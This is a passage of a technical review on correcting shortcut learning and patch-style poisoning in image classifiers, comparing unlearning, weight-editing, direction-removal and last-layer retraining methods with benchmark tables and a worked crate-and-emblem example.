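| No correction | 18.2% | – | 18.2% | – |
| Delete-and-retrain | 40.7% | 0.0 points | 19.5% | +0.1 points |
| Dampening | 83.4% | −5.7 | 18.2% | 0.0 |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.4 | 68.0% | −1.3 |

A single patched image was often enough for Potion to remove most of the effect, but not when the patch moved between corners. On CIFAR-10 with 500 patched images, Potion took about 11 seconds, compared with 141 for retraining. It also worked on a vision transformer trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. When 10% or more of the patched images were known, recovery was 97% for a fixed patch and 98% for the moving one, though the moving patch had done less harm to begin with. Recovery was only 81% for a faint wave pattern across the whole picture, which suggests that a semi-transparent watermark might be harder to remove than an opaque logo. On the full ImageNet, recovery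 from the fixed patch averaged 71%.

The stopping rule is a problem when correcting a logo shortcut. About a tenth of the patched CIFAR-10 images really were aeroplanes, so their labels were right and a successful correction shouldn't change the predictions for them. Schoepf and colleagues found that pushing the search to change those predictions too damages the network. They stop at 20% partly for this reason, and they suspect that the same mistake explains some of the accuracy lost in the original dampening experiments.

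Every tagged crate is like those aeroplanes. If the search continued until the network misclassified 80% of the tagged crates it used to recognise, it would have to destroy most of the network's ability to recognise crates. As with gradient ascent, the developer could instead stop when adding the emblem to held-out pictures no longer changes the predictions. Checking clean crates at each step is especially important because the weight for planks may cross the threshold soon after the weight for the emblem.

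### Later results that disagree

Goel and colleagues did not include gradient ascent in their comparison. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) did in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, and found that it did better on average than several newer methods. They corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by assigning random wrong labels, swapping labels between two classes, or adding a patch and a wrong label. The table averages over all three types of corruption and over ten values for the share of corrupted images that had been identified.

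| Method | Accuracy on corrupted images, by true label | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Delete-and-retrain | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 64.8% | 87.6% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Potion did well on the patch task, but its average was poor because it badly damaged networks when the corrupted images had nothing in common and no small group of weights was responsible. Retraining has the opposite weakness. From a few leftover patched images, the network learns a rule that it applies to every patched image, whereas leftover images with random labels affect only themselves. A logo is a shared pattern like the patch, so dampening should work better on it than retraining with an incomplete list.

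REM gives the network spare neurons. It first uses negative preference optimisation to remove what the original neurons learned from the identified images, then trains on all the data. During this training, the identified images all pass through the same group of spare neurons, which is meant to absorb the cue. REM then discards the spare neurons. With half of the patched images identified, the share of patched images to which the original neurons gave the wrong label fell from 99% to about 10% within five passes. For tagged crates, the first step would again push the network away from a correct label, so REM would need a different objective.

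Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, deal with a developer who has already deleted the forget set. Their method, RELOAD, relies on a gradient saved at the end of training:

∇L(forget set) = ∇L(all data) − ∇L(retain set).

RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent, resets selected weights to random values and fine-tunes the network on the retain set. It resets the weights with the smallest forget gradient relative to the gradient on all the data, on the theory that these already fit the forget set well. Dampening instead selects weights with a large ratio. Both rules can be useful because RELOAD adds up gradients, which may cancel, while dampening averages their squares. But their disagreement shows that researchers are still unsure which weights hold the unwanted information.

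With 100 patched CIFAR-10 images, RELOAD was highly accurate on patched images even when only ten of the 100 had been identified. On CIFAR-100, the bad teacher method did better than RELOAD, although Goel and colleagues had found it weak. A change in the experiment may explain both results. Newatia and colleagues corrected the identified images and put them back into the retain set. If that means they restored the true labels and left the patches in place, the network trained on images that contradict the shortcut. The earlier experiment had no such images. The equivalent for the crates would be to add pictures of other objects with emblems, because the tagged crates are already labelled correctly.

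### Finding the rest

Masking depends just as much on a complete search, and a nearly complete one can strengthen the association between the emblem and crates. Suppose the developer finds and masks 392 of the tagged crates and all four tagged pictures of other things. The eight remaining emblems are then all on crates. It would be better to leave the emblems on the other objects.

The developer can use the images she has found to help find the others. According to Goel and colleagues, how well this works depends on the number of known examples, the number of pixels and how subtle the mark is. A logo is designed to be noticed, whereas an attacker would choose a mark that is hard to see. She can also paste a clean copy of the logo onto thousands of pictures to train a detector. If the detector catches 98% of the tagged pictures and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, she has about 490 pictures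 to check by hand and misses about eight tagged crates. Accuracy may be much lower on pictures from another source, as it was for the ruler detector.

Another approach starts from a wrong prediction. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to trace the effect of a poisoning attack back to the training images responsible, and can do this with only one affected test image. Retraining without those images removed several kinds of attack, and the method outperformed five existing detectors. For a logo shortcut, the developer could make the test image by pasting the logo onto a barrel. Influence estimates are often unreliable for deep networks, so she should look at the images the method selects before deleting them.

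A dampened network might also help find the remaining tagged images. Goel and colleagues found that such a network classified even the patched training images by their true labels, and they suggest using it to relabel them. Tagged crates would keep their label, but the developer could start by checking the images whose "crate" score falls most after dampening.

She doesn't have to find every emblem if she can add some to other pictures. After she deletes the 392 tagged crates the detector found, eight tagged crates and the four tagged pictures of other objects remain, so 67% of the tagged pictures are still crates. Pasting the emblem onto 68 more pictures of other objects would lower this to 10%. This takes far less editing than balancing all 400 tagged crates, though full balancing doesn't require a list of the tagged images.

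## Editing the trained network instead of forgetting images

A developer who can find where a network represents the emblem can edit that part without a complete list of tagged images. In the logistic crate classifier, she would only have to set the emblem's weight to zero. A real network has no single input for the emblem, so she needs some images with and without it to locate its effect. These images don't have to come from the training set, and for a logo she can make them by pasting a clean copy onto ordinary pictures.

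### Changing one weight

In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) treat images that contain a spurious cue as a fictitious subclass. They remove this subclass by changing one weight per class in the last layer.

1. Copy the network and give the copy a new last layer that predicts whether the cue is present. Train only this layer.
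2. Score each of its weights by how much it contributes to recognising the cue.
3. Find the feature attached to the highest-scoring weight, and edit the weight attached to the same feature in the original network.

The score of a weight for class c, which here means the images with the cue, is

[H(G) / H(A)] · G_c · A_c.

A_c is the feature's total activation on those images, and G_c is the total size of the loss gradient for the weight. H is the entropy of each quantity's distribution across the classes, which is low when one class accounts for most of the total. Dividing by H(A) gives higher scores to features that respond to the cue and little else. For example, a feature with 90% of its activation on images with the cue has an entropy of 0.47 bits, while one that responds equally to both kinds of image has 1 bit, so the first scores about twice as high, other things being equal.

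The edit replaces the chosen weight wⱼ with

(1 − r)·wⱼ − r·(S + 1)/wⱼ,

where S is the sum of the squares of the class's other weights and r is the strength of the edit, between 0 and 1. At r = 1, the class's new decision boundary is at right angles to the old one. This works well for deleting a whole class. On CIFAR-10, a full edit of one weight lowered accuracy on the chosen class almost to zero and barely affected the others.

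A full edit is much too strong for a cue. In the logistic crate classifier, the weights are 4.5 for planks and 2 for the emblem, so S is 20.25 and the emblem's weight would become −10.6. The classifier would then give a crate with an emblem a 0.05% probability of being a crate. An r of about 16% would bring the emblem's weight to zero.

Hakemi and colleagues find r by binary search. They reject a value if average accuracy falls too much relative to the worst group's gain, or if a different group becomes the worst. This search requires the accuracy of each group, so someone has to label some images by both class and cue, although they describe the method as needing no group labels.

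The tests used ResNet-50 and three benchmarks, including CelebA and MetaShift. CelebA is a collection of face photographs in which the label is hair colour and the cue is gender. In MetaShift, the label is cat or dog and the cue is the surroundings, such as sofas for cats and bicycles for dogs. The gap in the table is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy.

| Benchmark | Worst-group accuracy before | After | Gap before | Gap after |
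|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3% | 93.2% | 24.4 points | 1.9 points |
| CelebA | 48.8% | 84.9% | 47.1 | 5.4 |
| MetaShift | 62.1% | 78.3% | 10.8 | 0.1 |

These are large improvements for such a small edit, but average accuracy, calculated by adding the gap to the worst-group accuracy, fell by 4.6 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA. It rose by 5.5 points on MetaShift. A vision transformer had a much smaller problem on Waterbirds before the edit, which raised its worst-group accuracy from 89.3% to 93.6% and lowered its average accuracy by only 0.6 points.

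The best strength was apparently 13% on Waterbirds and 65% on CelebA, where the network's features for gender and hair colour overlap more. If several features carry the cue, the one edited weight has to compensate for all of them, presumably by going past zero. The effects can then cancel on average but not in every picture.

The method also had trouble with a category that has no feature of its own. Hakemi and colleagues trained a network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, then removed individual digits as subclasses. This worked for every digit except 3, which they think shares its features with 8. A distinctive emblem should be easier to isolate, but the carton watermark might not be, because several classes in VGG-16 share the filters that respond to it.

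Finding the weight to change takes more data than changing it. Hakemi and colleagues trained the new last layer, which has about 4,000 weights, on 16,788 images of backgrounds for Waterbirds, 202,599 faces labelled by gender for CelebA, and only 749 images for MetaShift. Pasting a logo onto images would supply the labels automatically.

### Removing a direction

A layer's response to an image is a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one dimension per feature. If adding the emblem always moves the point in roughly the same direction, the developer can cancel that movement even when it involves many features. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduced two corrections based on this idea, under the name class artifact compensation, or ClArC. The projective version, P-ClArC, inserts a fixed step after one layer:

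x′ = x − [v·(x − z)]·v

Here x is the layer's response to an image, v is the unit vector in the cue direction, and z is the average response to clean images. The step gives every response the same component along v and does not change the components perpendicular to v.

Suppose a layer has two features and v is (0.6, 0.8). Adding the emblem moves an image by 5v, or (3, 4). The clean crate and the clean barrel in the table average to z = (2, 2.5), whose component along v is 3.2.

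| Picture | Response | Component along v | Response after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean crate | (4, 1) | 3.2 | (4, 1) |
| Clean barrel | (0, 4) | 3.2 | (0, 4) |
| Barrel with the emblem | (3, 8) | 8.2 | (0, 4) |
| Road sign without the emblem | (2, 5) | 5.2 | (0.8, 3.4) |

The edit moves the barrel with the emblem to exactly where the clean barrel is. If the next layer is linear with weights w, the edit has the same effect as replacing w with w − (w·v)v and adjusting the constant, so adding the emblem no longer changes any score. But the edit also moves the road sign, because its bold lettering resembles the emblem. The sign's distance from the barrel falls from 2.2 units to 1.0, so the network is more likely to confuse the two.

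To estimate v, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* trains a linear classifier to separate responses to images with and without the cue, and uses the classifier's weights as the direction. If the classifier is trained on all 10,000 pictures in the crate set, the direction could include planks, because the presence of planks correlates with the presence of the emblem at 0.61. Removing that direction would then make the network worse at recognising crates. Comparing tagged crates with clean crates avoids this, and comparing the same pictures before and after pasting in the emblem is better still.

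Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, measured how well estimated directions match the actual change in a ResNet-18's responses when they added a cue. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A linear classifier trained on edited pairs averaged only 0.10 for a green box in synthetic bird pictures and 0.34 for light reflections in skin photographs. Such a classifier can separate two sets of images even if its weights don't point in the direction that the cue shifts the responses. A second method, which estimates how the responses vary with the presence of the cue, averaged 0.82 and 0.62. It averaged 0.56 and 0.47 when they used existing tagged and clean images instead of edited pairs.

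### Adding the cue to other classes

The augmentative version, A-ClArC, balances the data by adding the cue to images of other classes, then continues training the existing network instead of retraining from scratch. The developer can add the cue to the pixels, or add the direction v to the responses of one layer and train only the layers after it.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* first tests this on digits, with a colour on 20% of the images in one class. Accuracy fell to about 10% for some of the networks when every test digit had that colour. After further training with the colour on 20% of the images in every class, accuracy was close to the usual 99%.

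The results on ImageNet were less consistent. The researchers trained VGG-16 for ten more passes on 100 of the classes, with and without added cues, then put each cue on every validation image. Adding the Chinese watermark in training made the network clearly more accurate on watermarked images than further training without it did. Adding a jigsaw pattern also helped, but accuracy on images with the pattern recovered only to about 50%. A watermark from the "garbage truck" class made little difference either way, perhaps because the network hardly relied on it. Accuracy on unaltered images did not visibly fall in any of these tests.

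Heatmaps for a carton picture suggest that the added cues were needed. A-ClArC reduced the relevance of the watermark, while ordinary further training increased it. The data for ordinary training still included the watermarked cartons, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen after deleting them.

Adding the direction inside the network gave stronger results for all four cues tested, but the tests added the same direction used in training. The tests therefore show that the network learned to ignore that direction, which may not match the real cue. In heatmaps, the correction reduced the relevance of three cues but missed much of a coloured pattern on ocarinas. The best layer also depended on the cue, as the jigsaw pattern was easiest to correct in the pixels and mannequin heads in a deep layer. A logo is more like the jigsaw pattern, so pasting it onto pictures is probably the better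 choice.

### When a fixed edit damages clean images

P-ClArC takes much less computation because it needs no further training, but the network can't adapt to what the edit removes. The method relies on clean images all having about the same component along v. The road sign violates this condition, and Bareeva and colleagues found that real images do too. In their skin-lesion network, pale skin and white patches, which could both matter to a diagnosis, produced a strong response along the direction for light reflections.

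The remedy, R-ClArC, applies the edit only when a condition is met. The condition can be that the network predicted a class associated with the cue (here, "crate"), that a separate detector found the cue, or both. The network first processes the image as usual. If the condition is met, the later layers run again on the corrected response.

Bareeva and colleagues tested this on ISIC 2019 with directions for three cues: coloured patches (which they call band-aids), skin markings and reflections. They also made a second test set by adding a reflection to every image. In the table, the conditional edit applies only when both the class and the detector match.

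| Network | Clean, no edit | Clean, fixed edit | Clean, conditional | Reflection added, no edit | Reflection, fixed edit | Reflection, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% | 50.1% | 45.1% | 50.3% |
| VGG-16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% | 20.1% | 56.8% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% | 57.9% | 51.7% | 63.0% |

The fixed edit lowered accuracy on clean images by 16 to 34 percentage points. EfficientNet-B0 seems to have stopped distinguishing the diagnoses altogether. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and appears to be averaged over the classes, was 8.5%. With eight classes, a classifier would get the same score by putting every image into one class that made up 51.5% of the data.

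The conditional edit avoided nearly all of this damage, partly because it had so little effect. On images with an added reflection, it raised accuracy by only 0.2 points for ResNet-18 and by 7 points for VGG-16, compared with 37 for VGG-16 from the fixed edit. Checking only the predicted class was often a better compromise. It raised accuracy on images with a reflection by 9.4 points for ResNet-18, 27.6 for VGG-16 and 7.8 for EfficientNet-B0. On clean images, accuracy did not fall for ResNet-18 and fell by 1.3 points for VGG-16, but it fell by 6.7 points for EfficientNet-B0.

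Results were similar on synthetic bird pictures. When the researchers removed directions for ten background objects at once, VGG-16's accuracy on clean images fell from 91.8% to 4.6%, but with the conditional edit it stayed at 91.8%. In another test, they added a green box to a third of one class's training pictures and gave those pictures the other class's label. The conditional edit raised ResNet-18's accuracy on pictures with the box from 12.1% to 97.0%, but it made no difference for VGG-16 or EfficientNet-B0. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that removing a single direction isn't always enough.

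Conditions are also useful when the same feature is misleading for one class and valid for another. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises horses by the striped hurdles they jump over. Removing stripes everywhere would make it worse at recognising zebras. But the network depends on the condition at every prediction, so a logo the detector misses keeps its full effect, as with masking at prediction time.

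### Retraining the last layer on balanced images

A developer can also keep the network's features unchanged and change how the network uses them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether networks that learn a shortcut also learn to recognise the object. They trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds, then tested it on the usual pictures and on birds against a plain grey background.

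| Share of training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, usual pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background recognised birds well once the background was removed. Starting from ImageNet weights probably helped, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch on pictures with a simple cue in the top half and the real signal in the bottom half. When the cue was always right, worst-group accuracy was 0%, but in two of three datasets a linear classifier could still recover the real signal from the network's features with high accuracy. It did much worse in the third, where the cue was a handwritten 0 or 1 and the signal was a photograph of a car or truck. When the cue was right 95% or 99% of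 the time, the classifier could recover the signal in all three.

Their correction, deep feature reweighting (DFR), freezes the rest of the network and trains a new last layer by logistic regression on a small set with equal numbers of images from each combination of label and cue. The set should consist of held-out images, because Kirichenko and colleagues got considerably worse results when they reused the training data. For the crates, the developer could paste the emblem onto half of the held-out images in every class.

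In the comparison by Hakemi and colleagues, DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 72.8% on MetaShift. It did about as well as the single-weight edit on Waterbirds, better on CelebA and worse on MetaShift. It therefore isn't clear that changing only one weight has an advantage when a balanced set is available, although the smaller edit is easier to inspect and reverse.

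DFR can only use information that reaches the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that networks sometimes discard important information about the object before that layer. They train the new classifier on selected features from every layer and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

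### A version without cue labels

Assembling a balanced set requires identifying the cue first. When the cue is unknown, *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for shortcuts in the network's mistakes. If the network labels some barrels "crate", whatever its responses to those barrels have in common with its responses to actual crates may be a shortcut.

Their method takes held-out images and selects those with confident predictions, including images with a high loss. It then learns a small set of directions, such that the part of an image's response along those directions is enough to produce the network's prediction. Finally, it retrains the last layer to minimise

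λ · L(images) / L(shortcut parts),

where both losses use the true labels and λ is a constant. This rewards the network for classifying whole images correctly and for failing when it has only the shortcut part.

The table shows worst-group accuracy. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays, where the cues are race and gender. In this comparison, DFR also had no cue labels, so it could balance only the classes.

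| Data | No correction | DFR with class labels only | ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 72.2% | 83.4% |
| CheXpert | 22.0% | 72.7% | 75.0% |

ShortcutProbe's advantage on Waterbirds is well within the variation between runs. Its advantage on CelebA is large, but it still falls short of the 88.3% that DFR achieves with cue labels in Hakemi and colleagues' comparison. Random directions also improved CheXpert results, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on finding the actual shortcut.

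The method still needs images that expose the shortcut. Zheng and colleagues saw little improvement when they used the Waterbirds training set, because the network already classified most of those images correctly. In the crate set, emblems on other objects are so rare that a held-out set with similar proportions might contain none. The loss on the shortcut parts could also turn the emblem into evidence against "crate", because this loss falls when the network misclassifies tagged crates from the emblem alone. A developer who knows about the emblem would do better to paste it onto pictures and use DFR.

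### Silencing units in a sparse autoencoder

Single features in the last hidden layer often respond to both the object and the cue, so turning one off, or reducing its weight, can affect both. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, cite this finding from earlier work, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). They try to separate the two with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its input through a larger hidden layer in which most units are close to zero. Its loss for an input x is

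‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|hⱼ|,

where x̂ is the reproduction and hⱼ is the activation of hidden unit j. The second term encourages the autoencoder to use few units for each image, so individual units tend to represent more specific things.

Ahsan and colleagues train the autoencoder on the classifier's last hidden layer. They then calculate how strongly each autoencoder unit correlates with the presence of the cue and set the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero. The autoencoder reconstructs the hidden layer's response from the remaining units and passes the reconstruction to the classifier's original last layer.

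They tested this on Waterbirds and on skin-lesion photographs with coloured patches. In the lesion data, the worst group was malignant lesions with a patch. The table compares worst-group accuracy for the autoencoder (SAE) and DFR, with 25 or 200 labelled images for each combination of label and cue.

| Data and network | No correction | SAE, 25 images | DFR, 25 images | SAE, 200 images | DFR, 200 images |
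|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| Lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |

The autoencoder's main advantage is that it works with few labels. With 100 images in total, DFR made ResNet-50 worse on the lesions, probably because a last layer with 2,048 inputs can overfit so few examples. With 800 images, the two methods were about equal on ResNet-50. On AlexNet, an older network, DFR did better than the autoencoder on Waterbirds with either number of images, and on the lesions with 800.

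The lesion results allow a rough comparison with mask-and-retrain on the same kind of cue. In Nauta and colleagues' study, masking the patches and retraining raised sensitivity to malignant lesions with an inserted patch from 19.1% to 51.2%. Silencing units in ResNet-50 raised sensitivity to such lesions from 33.5% to 74.9%, and average accuracy over the four groups from 71.6% to 83.0%. These results suggest that a developer needn't assume masking will remove more of the shortcut, but they don't show that editing is better, because the networks and test images differ and Nauta and colleagues retrained only the last few layers.

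The method also worked when the labelled images all came from one class. ResNet-50 still reached 74.3% using only 25 images of benign lesions with a patch and 25 without. This is encouraging for the crates, where tagged and clean examples of the target class are easy to find but tagged examples of other classes are scarce.

Accuracy stayed about the same until Ahsan and colleagues had silenced more than 70% of the units, so the exact number silenced hardly matters below that point. But such a long plateau suggests that many of the units do very little. They didn't compare their choice of units with a random one, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the correlations.

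### What each edit requires and leaves unchanged

| Method | Information needed | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-weight edit | Images with and without the cue, and group accuracies to set the strength | One last-layer weight per class | All other weights |
| P-ClArC | Images with and without the cue, preferably in pairs | A fixed step after one layer | All weights |
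| R-ClArC | The same, plus the affected classes or a cue detector | The same step, for some images | All weights, and predictions when the condition fails |
| A-ClArC | A copy of the cue or its direction, and training images | The layers after the point where the cue enters | Any earlier layers |
| DFR | Held-out images balanced by label and cue | The last layer | All earlier layers |
| ShortcutProbe | Held-out images with class labels, including revealing mistakes | The last layer | All earlier layers |
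| Sparse autoencoder | Some images labelled for the cue, and responses to train the autoencoder | An added autoencoder with silenced units | All weights |

For a known logo, DFR with pasted emblems is a sensible first choice because the developer can make the balanced set herself, and the new last layer can adjust to the object and the emblem together. The projection is quicker, but it is risky without a careful check of clean images from every class, given the losses in Bareeva and colleagues' experiments. After DFR, the earlier layers still detect the emblem, so further training could connect it to "crate" again.

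## Testing whether the shortcut can be restored

A corrected network may label a barrel with an emblem correctly because it no longer uses emblems, or because other features outweigh the emblem, which still raises the score for "crate". In July 2026, Lu and Ji published the Association Restoration Test (ART) to distinguish these cases. ART strengthens any remaining trace of the cue in the network's internal features, then measures whether the network's own last layer starts making shortcut errors again.

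### Readable, usable and removed associations

In the logistic crate classifier, a clean barrel scored −1.5 and the emblem added 2, so the classifier gave a barrel with the emblem a 62% probability of being a crate. The table shows three ways a correction could fix this. In each, the clean barrel now scores −3, a 5% probability of being a crate, and the classifier labels the barrel with the emblem correctly.

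| State of the association | Emblem feature on a tagged barrel | Weight of that feature | Probability of "crate" | Probability if the feature doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 1 | 2 | 27% | 73% |
| Decoupled | 1 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Removed | 0 | 2 | 5% | 5% |

Researchers often look for leftover information with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a network's frozen features. A probe could detect the emblem in both the suppressed and the decoupled network, because the feature is 1 with an emblem and 0 without one. But the probe learns its own weights, so it can't show whether the original last layer uses the feature. Only the suppressed network would call the barrel a crate if the emblem were more prominent.

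A probe can also succeed on a network that never learned the class it is testing for. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, researchers removed one class from CIFAR-10 classifiers. After unlearning with random labels, the networks never predicted that class, yet a probe recognised 92.5% of its test images. The figure was 74.8% after SCRUB and 67.1% after NegGrad+, but it was also 77.4% for networks retrained without the class, because their features for the other nine classes were enough to distinguish it. Yong and colleagues found that dampening reduced accuracy on a removed class to 0% while a probe still reached 70%, a result that is hard to interpret without a retrained network for comparison. A network that had never seen the emblem would probably also have features for bold colours and lettering that a probe could use to detect it.

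For removed classes, *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports probe accuracy, which depends on real labelled images, separately from how well someone can recover the class with only the released network and synthetic inputs.

### Finding, gating and restoring the cue

ART needs images with labels for both class and cue, and it works on the responses of the last hidden layer.

1. **Find.** For each class, estimate the direction v in which the response changes when the cue is present. Comparing images within one class helps to separate the cue from the object. ART also takes out a share ρ of whatever lies along the general direction that separates the classes. By default, ρ is one half.
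2. **Gate.** Discard directions that are weak or poorly supported by the data.
3. **Restore.** Amplify each image's component along the direction for its true class, then pass the result to the original last layer.

In a simplified form, the restored response is

h′ = h + β·g·[v·(h − m)]·v.

Here h is the original response, m is the average response for the class, and g is 1 if the direction passed the gate and 0 if it didn't. The strength β is 2 by default, which triples the response's distance from the average along v.

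Suppose half of the barrels in the test images carry an emblem. The emblem feature is 1 for these barrels and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.5. For a barrel with an emblem, the feature is 0.5 above the average, so ART adds 2 × 0.5 = 1. This doubles the feature to 2, as in the last column of the table, and the suppressed network labels the barrel a crate.

Because the last layer is linear, the restored response changes the score of a class with weights w by

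β·g·[v·(h − m)]·(w·v).

In the decoupled network, w·v is zero, so amplifying v by any amount leaves the score unchanged. If the network no longer responds to the cue at all, there is no direction to amplify.

### Unlearning aimed at an association

Researchers usually use NegGrad+, SCRUB, SalUn and dampening to make a network forget whole classes or specific images. No images teach only the association between a label and a cue, since a picture of a waterbird on water also teaches the network what waterbirds look like. Lu and Ji therefore adapted the four methods to weaken that association while preserving accuracy on the main task.

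Such an adaptation would normally use images that follow the shortcut for forgetting and images that contradict it to preserve accuracy on the task. NegGrad+, for example, would raise the loss on images of waterbirds on water and lower it on images of waterbirds on land. Both changes push the network to give less weight to water. SCRUB, SalUn and dampening would also use images that follow the shortcut as the forget set. All of these methods would need a cue label for each training image used.

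Lu and Ji ran ART on networks corrected in these ways, and on networks trained or corrected by other methods. The other methods included balance-and-retrain, group DRO, last-layer retraining (DFR) and Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a second network with more weight on the images the first one got wrong. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and SpuCoDogs, which contains photographs of large and small dogs, with an outdoor or indoor setting as the cue.

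| Data | Correction | Worst-group accuracy before ART | Drop | After ART | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | None | 11.8% | 7.3 points | 4.5% | 62% |
| Waterbirds | Balance-and-retrain | 50.3% | 3.0 | 47.3% | 6% |
| Waterbirds | DFR | 81.3% | 9.2 | 72.1% | 11% |
| Waterbirds | Adapted NegGrad+ | 38.9% | 28.2 | 10.7% | 72% |
| CelebA | Adapted NegGrad+ | 81.8% | 35.7 | 46.1% | 44% |
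| SpuCoDogs | Adapted NegGrad+ | 70.6% | 36.2 | 34.4% | 51% |
| SpuCoDogs | Adapted SCRUB | 55.8% | 45.8 | 10.0% | 82% |

On Waterbirds, adapted NegGrad+ raised worst-group accuracy to more than three times the uncorrected network's 11.8%, but ART erased the whole gain and left accuracy slightly below 11.8%. The uncorrected network lost fewer points under ART only because its accuracy was already so low.

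The next table shows how many percentage points worst-group accuracy fell and shortcut errors rose for each correction. A shortcut error occurs when the network predicts the label that usually accompanies the cue.

| Correction | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 / 35.9 | 22.8 / 17.2 | 31.4 / 32.0 |
| Balance-and-retrain | 3.0 / −7.0 | 2.7 / 9.8 | 2.2 / −10.0 |
| Group DRO | 8.7 / 17.6 | 23.7 / 12.3 | 10.8 / −4.3 |
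| DFR | 9.2 / 38.2 | 24.5 / 15.6 | 11.4 / 15.6 |
| JTT | 7.1 / 18.0 | 26.8 / 18.4 | 11.4 / 11.3 |
| Adapted NegGrad+ | 28.2 / 37.0 | 35.7 / 19.0 | 36.2 / 34.4 |
| Adapted SCRUB | 19.9 / 38.4 | 32.8 / 19.8 | 45.8 / 44.4 |
| Adapted SalUn | 12.8 / 39.4 | 28.9 / 17.7 | 44.4 / 40.3 |
| Adapted dampening | 20.1 / 42.6 | 47.8 / 21.4 | 21.0 / 20.5 |

On every dataset, balance-and-retrain had the smallest drop, and the four unlearning methods had larger drops than group DRO, DFR and JTT. But on CelebA, those three also lost between 23.7 and 26.8 points. Training or correcting a network with methods designed for shortcuts therefore does not guarantee that the network can no longer use the association.

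The DFR figures for Waterbirds are inconsistent. In Lu and Ji's other results, the rate of shortcut errors never exceeds the worst group's error rate, as one would expect if they calculated it over images in which cue and label disagree. After ART, the DFR network's worst group had an error rate of 27.9%, so the network's rate of shortcut errors can't have risen by the reported 38.2 points. Either one of the figures is wrong or the calculation differed, so DFR's apparent stability on Waterbirds is doubtful.

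Probes detected the cue about as well after correction as before it, so they didn't reveal these differences. Lu and Ji trained the probes within each class so that they couldn't succeed just by recognising the bird or the hair colour, and accuracy was still above 70% for most corrections. They treat accuracy above 70% as clear evidence that the cue is readable, and a drop of more than 15 points under ART as a substantial restoration. By these cut-offs, DFR and group DRO came closer to decoupling on SpuCoDogs, while all four unlearning methods left a shortcut that the last layer could still use.

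### Date stamps on skin lesions

Lu and Ji's date-stamp experiment is the closest to the logo case, because a date stamp is also a small artificial mark that can be added to any picture. They stamped training photographs from ISIC 2019, melanomas more often than other lesions, so "melanoma" was the target class. They then ran the classifier on every test photograph with and without a stamp, as in a cue-insertion test, and estimated a separate stamp direction for each kind of lesion.

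Balance-and-retrain was again largely stable. ART lowered worst-group accuracy by 31.8 points for DFR and by 17.9 points for adapted dampening. For group DRO and adapted NegGrad+, it mainly increased the number of stamped non-melanoma lesions that the network labelled as melanoma. This error increased less for adapted SCRUB and SalUn.

After DFR, amplifying the stamp direction still had an effect, so the new last layer had not stopped using the stamp entirely. A developer who plans to paste emblems onto held-out pictures and retrain the last layer could have the same problem. She could paste emblems of several sizes and contrasts into the balanced set, then test the network with an emblem bolder than any likely to appear in use.

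### How far to trust the result

The main objection to ART is that it creates responses that real pictures might never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that edits to a network's features often have this effect. In the paper's simplest example, the normal responses for a class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal position of one point on the edge with the vertical position of another can give a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Such a point may be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, or it may activate parts of the network that ordinary pictures don't.

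The second danger is limited in ART because only the linear last layer comes after the edit, so there are no hidden later stages to activate. But the size of the edit still matters, since the average drop on CelebA was 32.2 points at β = 2 and only 4.2 at β = 0.25. Lu and Ji describe the default as a stress test. The drop at β = 2 can't be taken as an estimate of the errors users would see without evidence that real cues can shift responses by a similar amount.

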